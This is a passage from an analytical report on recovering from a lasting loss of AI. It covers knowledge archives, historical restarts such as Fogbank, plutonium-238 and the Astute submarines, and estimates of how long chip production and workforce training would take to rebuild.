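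People would have to check those explanations, though. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof published with it. A company could make the same mistake by filing a clear, confidently written manual that describes a slightly different program from the one it runs.

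Written records are less adequate for most technical systems than for the Riemann proof. Lean checks every step of the proof, but software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Unlike a theorem, software also needs maintenance. When a town replaces a pump at its waterworks, for example, someone who understands the control program has to update it.

### What a usable archive holds

These cases suggest what an organisation should keep if it wants newcomers to be able to take over. For the water works, the list might look like this:

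| What to keep | At the water works |
|---|---|
| Source code and build tools | The control program, the exact compiler and libraries that turn it into a working file, and the steps for installing it |
| Reasons for the design | Why pump 3 must never start before pump 2, and which other arrangements the engineers tried and rejected |
| Material and calibration data | The grade of rubber in the seals, acceptable substitutes, and what each chlorine sensor should read in a sample of known strength |
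| Test suites | Known inputs and correct outputs, for each part as well as for the whole plant |
| Fault histories | What the crew saw, what they first suspected, what the cause was and how they fixed it |
| Worked training cases | Old faults for learners to solve, with the answers in a separate envelope |
| Recordings of experts | Film of an operator clearing a blocked filter while a beginner asks questions |

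The film includes a beginner because experts don't know what they are leaving out. An operator alone with a camera will explain what seems important, as the laser builders did, and may never mention the sound that means the valve is about to stick. A beginner who sees the operator stop to listen will ask why.

Material data should show which tolerances are strict and which are loose, so that nobody spends months machining a part more precisely than necessary. The data also have to cover substitutes, since suppliers close and batches vary. One source quoted by MacKenzie admitted that documentation for nuclear weapons "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and American weapons makers later had this problem when they tried to reproduce a material code-named Fogbank.

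Worked cases matter because people learn this kind of job by doing it. Naur compared learning a program to learning a musical instrument, which takes supervised practice. An archive can't supervise anyone, but if it includes real faults with hidden answers, learners can at least find out when they are wrong.

The archive also has to survive whatever removed the AI. The organisation needs at least one copy that is not connected to its network, because malware can destroy every connected copy, as it nearly did at Maersk in 2017. The files should be in simple formats that many programs can open. If the copy is on tape, the archive needs a working tape drive, a spare, and a computer that can run them. If it is encrypted, someone has to keep the key somewhere else.

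Paper can be read without equipment, but it is poorly suited to records that are very long or that a computer has to read. At 50 lines a page, the short Riemann proof would fill 1,520 pages, which fit on a shelf, while the original would fill 340,000. A computer couldn't use even the short one until somebody scanned or retyped it. The water works should print what its crew would need before any computer is running, such as valve maps, wiring diagrams, dosing tables and the instructions for restoring the rest of the archive.

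### Archives that already exist

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive launched in 2016 by the French research institute Inria, collects public source code from across the internet. It holds billions of files with their history of changes, so a reader can often see what a programmer changed and any note they left about it. This makes it a strong record of source code and a fairly useful record of why it was designed as it was. It does not cover the private software that runs most power stations, hospitals and water works, and it was never meant to hold calibration data or film of operators.

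GitHub's Arctic Code Vault is built to last longer but holds less about each program. In 2020 the company stored a snapshot of its public code, taken on 2 February, on reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago. The snapshot contains only the version of each project current on that date, without the history that might explain it. People wrote nearly all of the code because the snapshot predates AI agents, and this makes it easier to understand, but it lacks everything written since. GitHub also planned a human-readable guide, the Tech Tree, made up of existing works on programming, electronics, chip-making and older technologies. Such a guide could teach principles, like the physics the TEA laser builders already knew, but not which settings matter in a particular factory.

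Kiwix is free software for reading websites offline. English Wikipedia with its pictures takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory card, and anyone can make a copy now. No other archive here is as cheap or as easy to spread. But Wikipedia's rules exclude instruction manuals, so its articles explain what chlorination is but not how to dose a particular tank. Kiwix offers other collections, including repair guides, which are closer to what a technician would need.

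The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, runs a nuclear knowledge management programme that helps operators identify employees with knowledge nobody else has, interview them before they retire, and pair them with successors. The IAEA also shares reports of faults between countries. This work covers the items on the list that the other archives lack, especially fault histories and the knowledge of experts. However, the programme mostly supplies methods, and each operator has to keep its own records. It also serves an industry with strict regulators and long careers, and few other employers would do as much unless required to.

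Together the four cover much of the list, but not for any specific plant. A town would find public code in one place, general principles in another and good interviewing methods in a third, but it would still have to write down how its own pumps behave.

None of the four appears to have published a trial in which newcomers had to build or repair a working system from the archive alone. Checking that the files are intact is easier, but it would not have revealed what was missing from the articles on the TEA laser. Such a trial need not be expensive. The water works could give its archive and a spare control computer to two engineers from another town, take away their phones and AI tools, and ask them to get the program running and then fix a planted fault. Each time they got stuck, they would write down what they needed to ask. The operator who has worked there for thirty years could then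 add the answers to the archive, so the trial has to happen before that operator retires.

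## How long have lost technical capabilities taken to restore?

Some institutions have let their last experienced operators retire and then needed the job done again. Governments paid for several of these restarts, so auditors and researchers later worked out what had gone wrong and how much it had cost. None of the cases involved AI, but they resemble a lasting loss of AI infrastructure more closely than a four-day experiment or a cyberattack does, because nobody could wait for the old system to return.

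### A warhead material that nobody could make

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish these warheads and needed more Fogbank, which workers had last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), an audit for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The only production facility that remained was a small pilot plant.

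NNSA saw the danger and planned three safeguards. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. It carried out none of them properly. The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at its site in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules, leaving only half the planned time for relearning. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 for lack of money and resumed only in part. NNSA had already shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its review of an earlier refurbishment that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

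In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. A crash programme called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute it had shelved, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

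Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, explained the fault in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The old raw material contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and modern purification removed it. Like the builders of the TEA laser, the original workers had not known which detail mattered. A stored sample of the old raw material would have been more useful than their notes, because chemists could have compared it with the new.

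People still disagree about how much of the delay came from lost skill. Supporters of a new warhead cited Fogbank as evidence that the old ones could not be maintained for ever, which gave their opponents a reason to play the problem down. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and incompetent management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also blamed bad management, and pointed out that a later delay to the warhead came from a different part. GAO's account mostly supports the view that management was at fault, since NNSA wasted time it had set aside for relearning. But the two causes are hard to separate, because an organisation that has built no plant for 30 years has also lost practice at managing construction.

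### Plutonium for spacecraft

NASA powers some spacecraft with the heat from decaying plutonium-238, mostly where sunlight is too weak for solar panels. The United States stopped making it in 1988 and bought it from Russia until 2009. In 2011 the Department of Energy set out to produce it again.

The reactors that had made plutonium-238 were gone, so the US Department of Energy turned to two research reactors built for other work. Engineers had to design a new "target", the sealed tube that holds neptunium while a reactor turns some of it into plutonium-238. *History of Pu-238 Production Restart Efforts at Idaho National Laboratory* (Zillmer, Parkison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the engineers lacked reliable data on how the neptunium pellets would behave under irradiation. They therefore tested one pellet, then eight in a tube, then a full load of about 50. They could base much of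 the early safety analysis on a target that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee already used to make another radioactive material, californium-252.

By December 2015 Oak Ridge had made 50 grams of plutonium-238, about 1% of what one Mars rover carries, and it announced that it had restored a capability dormant for nearly 30 years (Oak Ridge Today's *Plutonium-238 produced at ORNL helps restores ability to power NASA space missions* (2015)). According to GAO's *DOE Could Improve Planning and Communication Related to Plutonium-238* (2017), the first samples contained impurities and failed the specification for spaceflight. Samples from a second batch passed in October 2016.

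Making larger quantities of plutonium-238 took much longer. Oak Ridge had enough staff to process only one batch at a time, and training new people on the equipment could take two years. Technicians pressed the pellets by hand, which exposed them to high doses of radiation, until a machine took over and more than tripled the output. Oak Ridge had first declared success after four years, but it did not send out its first production-scale shipment, 550 grams, until June 2023, after twelve years. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Pu-238 shipment quantity 'opens the tap' for space missions*, the programme manager, Adam Parkison, said the laboratory "had to start nearly from scratch" and called this shipment the real re-establishment of the country's ability to make the material.

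The original plan was to make at least 1.5 kilograms of plutonium a year by 2018, but the date slipped to 2026. One reason was that planners cut the output they expected from Oak Ridge's reactor from 2 kilograms a year to about 600 grams because other users needed the space. The full cost of the restart is not public, but NASA planned to pay the department about $103 million a year for plutonium production and related work, according to the NASA inspector general's report *NASA's Management of Its Radioisotope Power Systems Program* (2023).

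The new plutonium is of higher quality than the old stock, but far less of it will be made. The old plant made about 300 kilograms in 28 years, or nearly 11 a year, and the target is roughly a seventh of that rate. NASA could accept the lower rate partly because the department still had about 35 kilograms in store in 2017. But plutonium-238 loses a fifth of its heat in 30 years and half in about 87, and only about half of the store still met the specification. Staff now blend new material with old to make the old usable. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects that some fuel capsules made in 2018 will be too cool by 2028 for Dragonfly, a delayed mission to Saturn's moon Titan.

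### British submarines after the Cold War

Britain kept its submarine yard at Barrow, but employment there fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000 as orders dried up. Work on the Astute class began almost 20 years after the yard had designed its previous class, the Vanguard. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a RAND study for the Ministry of Defence, reports that the yard had kept some designers busy with surface ships, but those were far simpler than a nuclear submarine. Many suppliers had also left the business, so parts that planners had expected to reuse were no longer on sale.

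In March 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract for the first three boats with GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. The company had bought the Barrow yard during the competition, but it put its design team in Farnborough, near London, and did not bring in the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard. The ministry cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four. It also agreed to base payments on measures such as the amount of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed pipe before the design was finished and later had to rip some of it out.

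By mid-2002 the programme was at least three years late. The ministry then asked Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, for help. The company assigned about 100 designers and managers. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the rest sent drawings from the United States over a secure link. They adapted the design software, passed on newer building methods and helped to draw up a master plan, which the programme had lacked. One of the Electric Boat staff eventually became the project's director. Electric Boat had people with these skills because the United States had kept designing and building submarines after the Cold War.

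HMS *Astute* joined the navy in August 2010 with some of its trials unfinished. Britain's National Audit Office had estimated in 2009 that the boat was 57 months late and the contract £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price. RAND lists several causes besides lost skills, including high inflation and misplaced faith in the design software. It criticizes planners for allowing neither time nor money to rebuild the skills, but does not argue that Britain should have kept building submarines without a break.

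### Missiles, reactors and the stars

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States had not bought a Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, for about 18 years. The Army ordered 1,300 that May, with the last deliveries due by mid-2026. Raytheon, the manufacturer, took old test equipment out of storage and brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones. Some of the electronics were no longer on the market, so engineers had to redesign those parts. The company otherwise kept the old, labour-intensive design, because changing it to suit modern machinery would have required a long recertification.

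France began building a reactor at Flamanville in December 2007, 16 years after it had started its previous one. The reactor was due in 2012 but did not supply the grid until December 2024, by which time its cost had risen from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion. A 2019 review by Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of Peugeot, partly blamed a general loss of skills, especially in welding. The design was also new and difficult. China started building a reactor of the same type at Taishan in 2009 and had it running commercially in nine years. China had been building reactors continuously, which suggests that practice accounts for some of the difference, though its regulators and labour costs also differ.

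The US Naval Academy had a much easier task in restoring celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the stars. It stopped teaching the subject in 2006 and resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Sextants and textbooks were still on sale, and the academy for merchant officers had never stopped teaching it. But the first new lessons took only a few hours, which isn't enough to train a navigator.

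| Capability | Gap before the restart | What was left | Time to restore | Cost | Did the result match the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | At least 10 years | Few records, almost no experienced staff, a pilot plant | 8 years, one of them unplanned | $69 million overrun | Good enough for the refurbished warheads |
| Plutonium-238 | 23 years | An ageing stock; staff with related experience | 4 years to the first 50 grams, 12 to a production-scale shipment | About $103 million a year for production and related work | Higher quality, at about a seventh of the old rate |
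| British submarines | Almost 20 years between designs | The yard and under a quarter of its workforce | 13 years, nearly 5 of them unplanned | £1.35 billion overrun | A new design, with problems on entering service |
| Stinger missiles | About 18 years | The design, stored test equipment, retired staff | About 4 years from order to last planned delivery | No separate figure | Same basic design, some new electronics |
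| French reactors | 16 years | A large fleet of working reactors | 17 years, 12 of them unplanned | About €10 billion overrun | A new design |
| Celestial navigation | About 9 years | Books, sextants, teachers elsewhere | No figure, but it needed only teachers and class time | No figure | Basic lessons only |

### Why some restarts went faster

The length of the gap explains little of the difference in recovery times. The Stinger line had stood almost idle for longer than French reactor building had, yet it took a fraction of the time to restore. The size of the job matters more, as a missile is much simpler than a power station. Most of the 13 years for the *Astute* would have gone into designing and building a submarine anyway, so the table does not show that recovery itself takes about a decade. The years of delay beyond the plan are a better guide to the effect of lost skill, but bad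 management and unrealistic schedules also contributed to them.

Raytheon could use its own retired staff because people who had built the missile in their forties were still fit to teach in their seventies. If it had needed them ten years later, it might have had nobody to call. Britain had no comparable reserve, so it needed Electric Boat. Experts also can't help if the way the work is organised keeps them out. Besides the Vanguard designers at Barrow, Britain had dockyard staff in Plymouth who repaired and refuelled nuclear submarines. RAND thinks the dockyard staff could have prevented some of the problems in testing, but they worked for a different company and nobody involved them.

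Suppliers can hold up a restart even when the main factory is ready, and using old parts may not solve the problem. NASA planned to power its Moon rocket with 16 RS-25 engines built for the Space Shuttle, and also ordered new ones. NASA Watch (2023) reported that only five of the 16 were complete, because combining new systems with inherited parts had proved far harder than expected. NASA OIG (2024) found that costs had risen by about $6 billion and schedules had slipped by more than six years across the engine and booster contracts.

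People can tell when they have gone wrong if they have a clear test. Plutonium for spacecraft has to meet set requirements for heat output and chemical composition, so Oak Ridge learned within weeks of announcing its first 50 grams that the material wasn't good enough. A student navigator can check a position taken from the stars against the satellite reading. Fogbank was harder to judge because the United States no longer explodes nuclear weapons to test them. The Navy therefore wanted the exact material that had worked in earlier explosions, and for years computer models could not show whether a substitute would work. On the *Astute*, nobody had linked the design requirements to the tests that would check them, and problems came to light after the launch. In September 2007, for example, an oil pump failed and two of the boat's generators ran metal on metal.

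Overconfidence slowed the largest projects. NNSA and Britain both assumed that they still had a capability because they had once had it. NNSA expected to be able to make Fogbank again, and Britain expected new software to make up for missing designers.

### Many restarts at once

Each of these institutions relearned one capability at a time while the economy around it still worked. Britain could borrow designers from the United States, and NASA could power spacecraft with Russian plutonium until the United States made its own again. After a lasting loss of AI, many fields would need help at the same time, and Electric Boat might need the 100 people it lent Britain for its own work.

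Competition for the same experts could make a recovery take much longer. Suppose twelve factories each need a team of 50 specialist welders for a year, and only one such team exists. The last factory restarts after twelve years. If every team trains a second one while it works, the number of teams doubles each year and all twelve factories are running after four years. This optimistically assumes that a welder can learn the job in a year and that teaching doesn't slow the teachers down. But the example suggests that experts should start training others at once, even if the first few restarts take longer as a result.

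In other ways the cases make recovery look harder than it would be after a loss of AI. NNSA had to build a new plant, and Barrow had lost three-quarters of its workforce and many of its suppliers. A loss of AI next year would leave most factories, suppliers and experienced staff in place, though this advantage would shrink as firms cut staff or redesigned their plants so that only AI could run them.

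Nuclear weapons, reactors and submarines also have to meet unusually strict standards because a mistake could be catastrophic, whereas a firm relearning how to schedule deliveries can start badly and improve. Urgency might speed recovery too. The plutonium project could move slowly because NASA had a stock to draw on, but a country without reliable power would spend whatever it could. Money can't shorten every step, though. Oak Ridge could have hired more technicians, but each might still have needed two years of training.

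### Capabilities that never came back

The recorded cases are a biased sample. Auditors tend to investigate projects that have gone wrong, so a factory that restarted an old production line without trouble probably left no report, which makes restarts look slower than they usually are. Capabilities that were never restored are also missing from the record, and this opposite bias may be larger. An institution that gives up on a lost capability has no restart to audit, and the loss may go unnoticed if people find a way to do without it.

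GAO's Fogbank audit also describes the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which contained a special plastic that NNSA no longer made. Tests showed that the old plastic didn't work under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million developing a better one but never got it to hold its shape. Instead, the military dropped the requirement that the old plastic had failed, officials cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds, and workers took plastic from bombs that were being scrapped. GAO counts the schedule as met, but the cost of each bomb almost doubled and the bombs still fell short of some objectives.

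Other restarts are unfinished, so nobody can yet say how long they will take. The United States wants to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, each year at two sites, according to the Energy Communities Alliance. NNSA has budgeted $23.5 billion for the main building at one of them (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). Most of that will presumably pay for a very secure building rather than for relearning how to make pits. Spaulding and Asplund argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026) that the hurry is unnecessary, because a scientific panel found that the plutonium in existing weapons is ageing slowly and still performs well.

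Before planners try to restore anything, they should settle whether they still need it, a question that both the pits and the plastic raise. The B61's plastic failed a requirement from the 1960s, but the military no longer used the bomb in the conditions that the requirement covered. Telling NNSA this and formally changing the rule took about four years, during which NNSA's engineers were trying to invent a new plastic that wasn't needed.

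## How long would recovery from a lasting loss of AI take, and at what cost?

A lasting loss of AI could end with companies rebuilding the AI or with people learning to do the work without it. Planners would want to know how long each would take, because a hospital that expects its AI back in a year can postpone and borrow, while one that expects to wait ten years has to start training people immediately.

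They would also have to decide what counts as recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki say an assessment must name the functions that matter, measure how far they have declined, and state how much restoration is enough. They add that a recovered society need not have the same technologies or institutions as before. By that standard, a country with clean water and working hospitals has recovered even if its software improves more slowly than it used to.

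### The only published figure

Park and colleagues appear to have published the only estimate of how long a society would need to regain its unassisted capability. They estimated centuries, but their own equation does not support that.

Skills may not come back on their own. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which human capability can settle at a high level or a low one, with a threshold in between. In the model, heavy reliance on AI pushes capability down. If the AI disappears while people are still above the threshold, their capability recovers without special effort. If they have already fallen below it, they keep losing capability after the AI has gone, until somebody introduces apprenticeships, protected practice or retraining.

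That result is more pessimistic than Park and colleagues' model, in which people always recover once they stop delegating, however slowly. Nobody has tested either model against a real recovery, and the newer one predicts the level capability eventually reaches but not how many years that takes. But if capability doesn't return by itself, as Frimpong also argues, recovery begins only when somebody starts training people, which could be long after the AI stops.

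Without a usable published figure, an estimate has to come from its parts: how fast factories make chips, and how fast teachers make experts.

### Rebuilding AI when the factories survive

If a war or a deliberate shutdown destroyed every AI chip in use but spared the chip factories, the power supply and the data-centre buildings, the chips would be quick to replace. This is because the industry has grown so fast that it made most of them recently.

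Let P be the computing power that factories now produce each month, and suppose this output has been doubling every d months. Then t months ago it was P × 2^(−t/d). Adding up everything the factories have ever made gives the total stock:

stock = ∫₀^∞ P × 2^(−t/d) dt = P × d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × d × P

Remaking the whole stock at today's rate, P, would take 1.44d months (the stock divided by P). Half of the stock was made in the last d months, a quarter in the d months before that, and so on.

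Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so it doubles every nine months (d = 9). At that value of d, replacing all the computing power would take about 13 months, or nine if the factories could keep expanding at their recent pace.

Sales figures give nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the unit of comparison, up from about 16 million three months earlier. At 4 million a quarter, making 20 million takes 15 months. The formula gives 13 months because it uses the rate of output at the end of the quarter, which was higher than the quarter's average.

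Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, but much of that error cancels when calculating the replacement time. If Epoch has overestimated both the stock and the output by a third, the time needed to replace the stock stays the same. Epoch also does not subtract chips that have worn out, so the true stock is a little smaller and would take slightly less time to replace.

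Useful service could return well before the 13 months ended. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so one quarter's output could have re-equipped all three if governments had sent it to them first. Newer chips also do more of the work that people now rely on, such as running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If both had grown steadily, today's factories could replace the capacity for running agents in about eight months.

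But new chips can't run anything until technicians install them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. The companies would also need an intact copy of each trained model. A firm that had lost every copy would have to train a new model, which takes months and a great many of the new chips.

The 13-month figure applies only if everyone wants AI back. If governments had shut it down because it was dangerous, recovery time would depend on when they felt able to trust a new system, which can't be predicted from factory output.

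### When the factories are gone too

Losing the chip factories adds years to recovery. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the chipmaker TSMC, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Wei said there were "no shortcuts," even though TSMC could not meet demand and was about to spend up to $56 billion in a year on expansion.

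The calculation then has three parts. Builders need B months to put up new plants, and the plants need R months to reach today's output. If output rises steadily during those R months, the plants make half as much as they would at full speed, so the delay from the slow start is R/2. After that comes the same 13 months as before:

T = B + R/2 + 1.44d

| What the loss leaves standing | Calculation, in months | Time to replace all the computing power |
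|---|---|---|
| Factories and power; output keeps growing | 9 | 9 months |
| Factories and power; output stays at today's rate | 13 | 13 months |
| Factories and power; output halves | 2 × 13 | 26 months |
| Power only; quick rebuilding | 24 + 6 + 13 | 3.6 years |
| Power only; slow rebuilding | 36 + 12 + 13 | About 5 years |
| Neither; slow rebuilding after a four-year wait for transformers | 48 + 12 + 13 | About 6 years |

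The last row is included because chip plants and data centres can't run without power, and large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a big customer or power station, are slow to arrive. An industry survey in the International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables. pv magazine (2026) also reported waits of up to four years in the United States. Average waits are lower. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in Power Magazine, put them at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid.

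Much of that time is spent waiting in a queue. The IEA found that waits had doubled since 2021, although transformers have not become twice as hard to build. A government could move a chip plant to the front of the queue, and data centres would stop competing for transformers, at least at first. A war that wrecked the grid would lengthen the queue. If it also hit the transformer factories, replacing their specialised machinery could take another two to four years, according to a Hitachi Energy executive quoted in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). The executive said the time needed to train engineers was a further limit, because manufacturers often design each large transformer for a single project.

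All the recovery times for lost factories assume that the world can replace every plant at once, which is optimistic. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers alone would take at least three years and $350 billion, an effort it called unprecedented. Both figures are probably too low now, because the most advanced plants cost more and Taiwan has built many more of them.

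But partial survival would help a lot. If a tenth of the world's capacity for making AI chips survived, it would produce as much in three years as the whole industry makes in 3.6 months, or 28% of the lost stock. At recent growth rates, the world would have had that much computing power only 16 months before the loss, so a country might have a fair amount of AI again while the new plants were still being built.

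### How long it takes to train people

An experienced worker who is only out of practice may recover a skill in weeks or months. Recovery takes the full training time when nobody can do the job without AI, or when a service needs many more people than it has, such as a benefits office with 100 clerks and enough work for 500.

Training times for several essential jobs are well known, at least in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration expects air traffic controllers to take two to three years to qualify fully. The electricians' union IBEW and employers run an apprenticeship for power-line workers that includes 7,000 hours on the job. Reactor operators must pass a Nuclear Regulatory Commission examination. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the usual education of software developers and doctors.

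| Job | Usual time to train | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | 2 to 3 years | Some months at an academy, then supervised work at one control centre or tower |
| Power-line worker | About 3.5 years | Paid work beside qualified people, with classes |
| Reactor operator | 1.5 to 2 years, usually after about 3 years at a power plant | Classes, a simulator, and a licence for one plant |
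| Software engineer | About 4 years | A degree, though some people start work without one |
| Doctor | 11 to 17 years | Four years of college, four of medical school, three to nine of hospital training |

Some of these training times would shrink in an emergency. British students start medical school straight from secondary school, which saves several years, and junior doctors treat patients long before they finish training. A programmer can do useful work after a few months. Other times, such as those for air traffic controllers, would be hard to cut. Roughly a third of American controller trainees fail at the academy, and a controller who moves to a busier airport has to qualify again there, so the training time reflects the difficulty of the job as much as the paperwork.

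The figures are also for people who train in working schools with experienced teachers, and such schools could be the scarcest resource after a long reliance on AI.

### Teachers who can't leave their jobs

If a trade had 1,000 experts left and each could train two people over four years, it would have 3,000 trained people at the end of that time. If the newcomers could also teach, there would be 9,000 after eight years and 27,000 after twelve. If one person in ten left during each four-year round, the totals would be 2,700 after four years and about 7,300 after eight.

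This growth depends on every expert teaching full-time. After a loss of AI, most of them would be busy keeping the power on. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 have to do this. The other 200 can teach, and they train 400 people in the first four years. The trade then has 1,400 experts, and 600 of them can teach the next group.

If M is the number of experts the service needs and N is the number at the start, the number after k rounds of training is:

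M + (N − M) × 3^k

| Experts who must keep working | Start | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 | 11,400 | 33,000 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,600 | 6,200 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A trade can grow only if its service can spare experts to train others. If the service needs 800 of the 1,000 experts, a trade that needs 9,000 people won't have them until the fourth round of training ends in year 16, instead of in year 8. If the service needs all 1,000, the trade never grows, even though it has lost no one.

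Degraded operation can therefore speed up recovery as well as allow more time for it. If the service cuts its output so that 600 experts can run it instead of 800, the number of teachers doubles from 200 to 400, and the trade grows past 9,000 people four years sooner. Managers would find this hard because, in the first winter, engineers who were teaching would seem to be neglecting repairs to the grid.

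The example is too pessimistic in that apprentices do real work from early on, which frees some of the experts. But it is also too optimistic, because it assumes that someone who finished training last month teaches as well as someone with twenty years' experience. The ratio of two trainees to an expert is also only an assumption, and the right number depends on the work. A lecturer can teach a hundred people at once, but a line worker up a pole can supervise perhaps one or two.

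### The slowest necessary skill

A service recovers only when the slowest of its essential parts has recovered. Suppose a hospital wants to perform operations again, and new people have to be trained for every role it depends on: line workers for its power supply (3.5 years), a reactor operator at the plant that generates the power (2 years, for someone who already has plant experience), a software engineer (4 years) and an anaesthetist (12 years in the United States). The average training time is a little over five years. After five years the hospital would have power and working computers, but it couldn't safely operate on patients until the anaesthetist finished training in year 12.

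Recovery time also depends on how many skills a service needs. Suppose it needs 20, and each has a 90% chance of returning within five years, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are back by then is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A minister who hears only that each skill is very likely to be ready in time could promise a date that the service will probably miss.

Chip-making can depend heavily on one small input. BCG and SIA give the example of C4F6, a gas used to etch some memory chips and advanced processors. Worldwide sales were only about $250 million in 2019, but a plant set up to use the gas can't switch to anything else. Losing supply from one of the three largest producing countries could cost makers of one type of memory chip $10 billion to $18 billion in sales, and if the loss were permanent, their output might fall short for two to three years. BCG and SIA count more than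 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has at least 65% of the world market.

Recovery time depends on the skill that takes longest to rebuild and has no substitute. Hospitals short of anaesthetists, for example, have alternatives. American hospitals already use specially trained nurses, who take less time to train than doctors, to give anaesthetics. A hospital could also hire an anaesthetist from abroad or use simpler techniques for some operations. Identifying the skill that limits recovery requires people who know the service in detail, because it may well be an obscure speciality that nobody would think to put on a national list.

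Training money therefore does the most good when spent on the bottleneck. Having the line workers ready a year early would have other benefits, but the hospital would still not operate until year 12.

### A range for each kind of loss

The two routes run at the same time, and whichever finishes first brings the service back. This gives very rough ranges:

| Kind of loss | Return of AI | Return of unassisted skill | What ends the shortage |
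|---|---|---|---|
| Chips destroyed, factories intact | About 1 to 2 years | Months for people who are out of practice; 2 to 4 years for new staff in many trades | Probably AI, with retrained people filling the gap |
| Factories destroyed as well | About 4 to 6 years, with some AI sooner | The same, but 8 to 16 years where few teachers are left | Either, depending on the trade |
| Deliberate shutdown | No date | The same | People |

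In the first row's scenario, a country would need enough people to run degraded services for a year or so. Training a new generation of doctors might be wasteful in that case, but it would be necessary after a deliberate shutdown.

The columns also affect each other. Building a chip plant takes thousands of skilled people, and if chipmakers had come to rely on AI, they would have to recover those skills before they could start on the hardware. The times for rebuilding AI come from an industry in which everything else is working. Some past restarts of lost capabilities took more than a decade in a healthy economy, which suggests leaving a wide margin.

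The ranges for unassisted skill don't cover supersession, where the wait lasts until AI returns or somebody finds another method.

### Recovery after a collapse

Writers on global catastrophes have considered a far worse case, the collapse of civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could rebuild it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thought recovery was likely even if 99% of people died. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined population losses of up to 99.99% in 2020 and judged it unlikely that the survivors would die out. In *The Knowledge* (2014), the scientist Lewis Dartnell set out what survivors would need to relearn, hoping that good instructions could spare them centuries of trial and error.

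These are mostly judgements about whether people would recover, and they are much vaguer about when. Humanity first took more than 10,000 years to get from farming to factories. Survivors would start with crops, scrap metal and books, so a second attempt should be faster. Sienicki and Sienicki write that capacities could stay reduced for "generations or centuries" while recovery remains possible, and that missing a deadline for recovery does not mean a society has permanently lost the ability to recover.

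A loss of AI would leave nearly everyone alive and most machines working. Recovery would therefore take centuries at most, and it would take that long only if something much worse happened at the same time.

### What comparable losses would cost

The cost of rebuilding is fairly easy to estimate. Epoch AI expected companies to be spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Thirteen months of spending at that rate comes to about $1.1 trillion. If Taiwan's chip plants were also lost, replacing them would add at least $350 billion, based on BCG and SIA's figure.

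Training people costs far less than the chips. Expanding the trade in the example from 1,000 to 9,000 experts means training 8,000 people for four years each, which comes to $1.9 billion at $60,000 a year in wages. Even a hundred such trades would cost less than a fifth as much as the chips. Training is limited by a shortage of teachers and time, which money can only partly buy.

The largest cost would be the work that goes undone while everyone waits. Nobody has estimated this properly for AI, but researchers have done so for other things that modern economies rely on:

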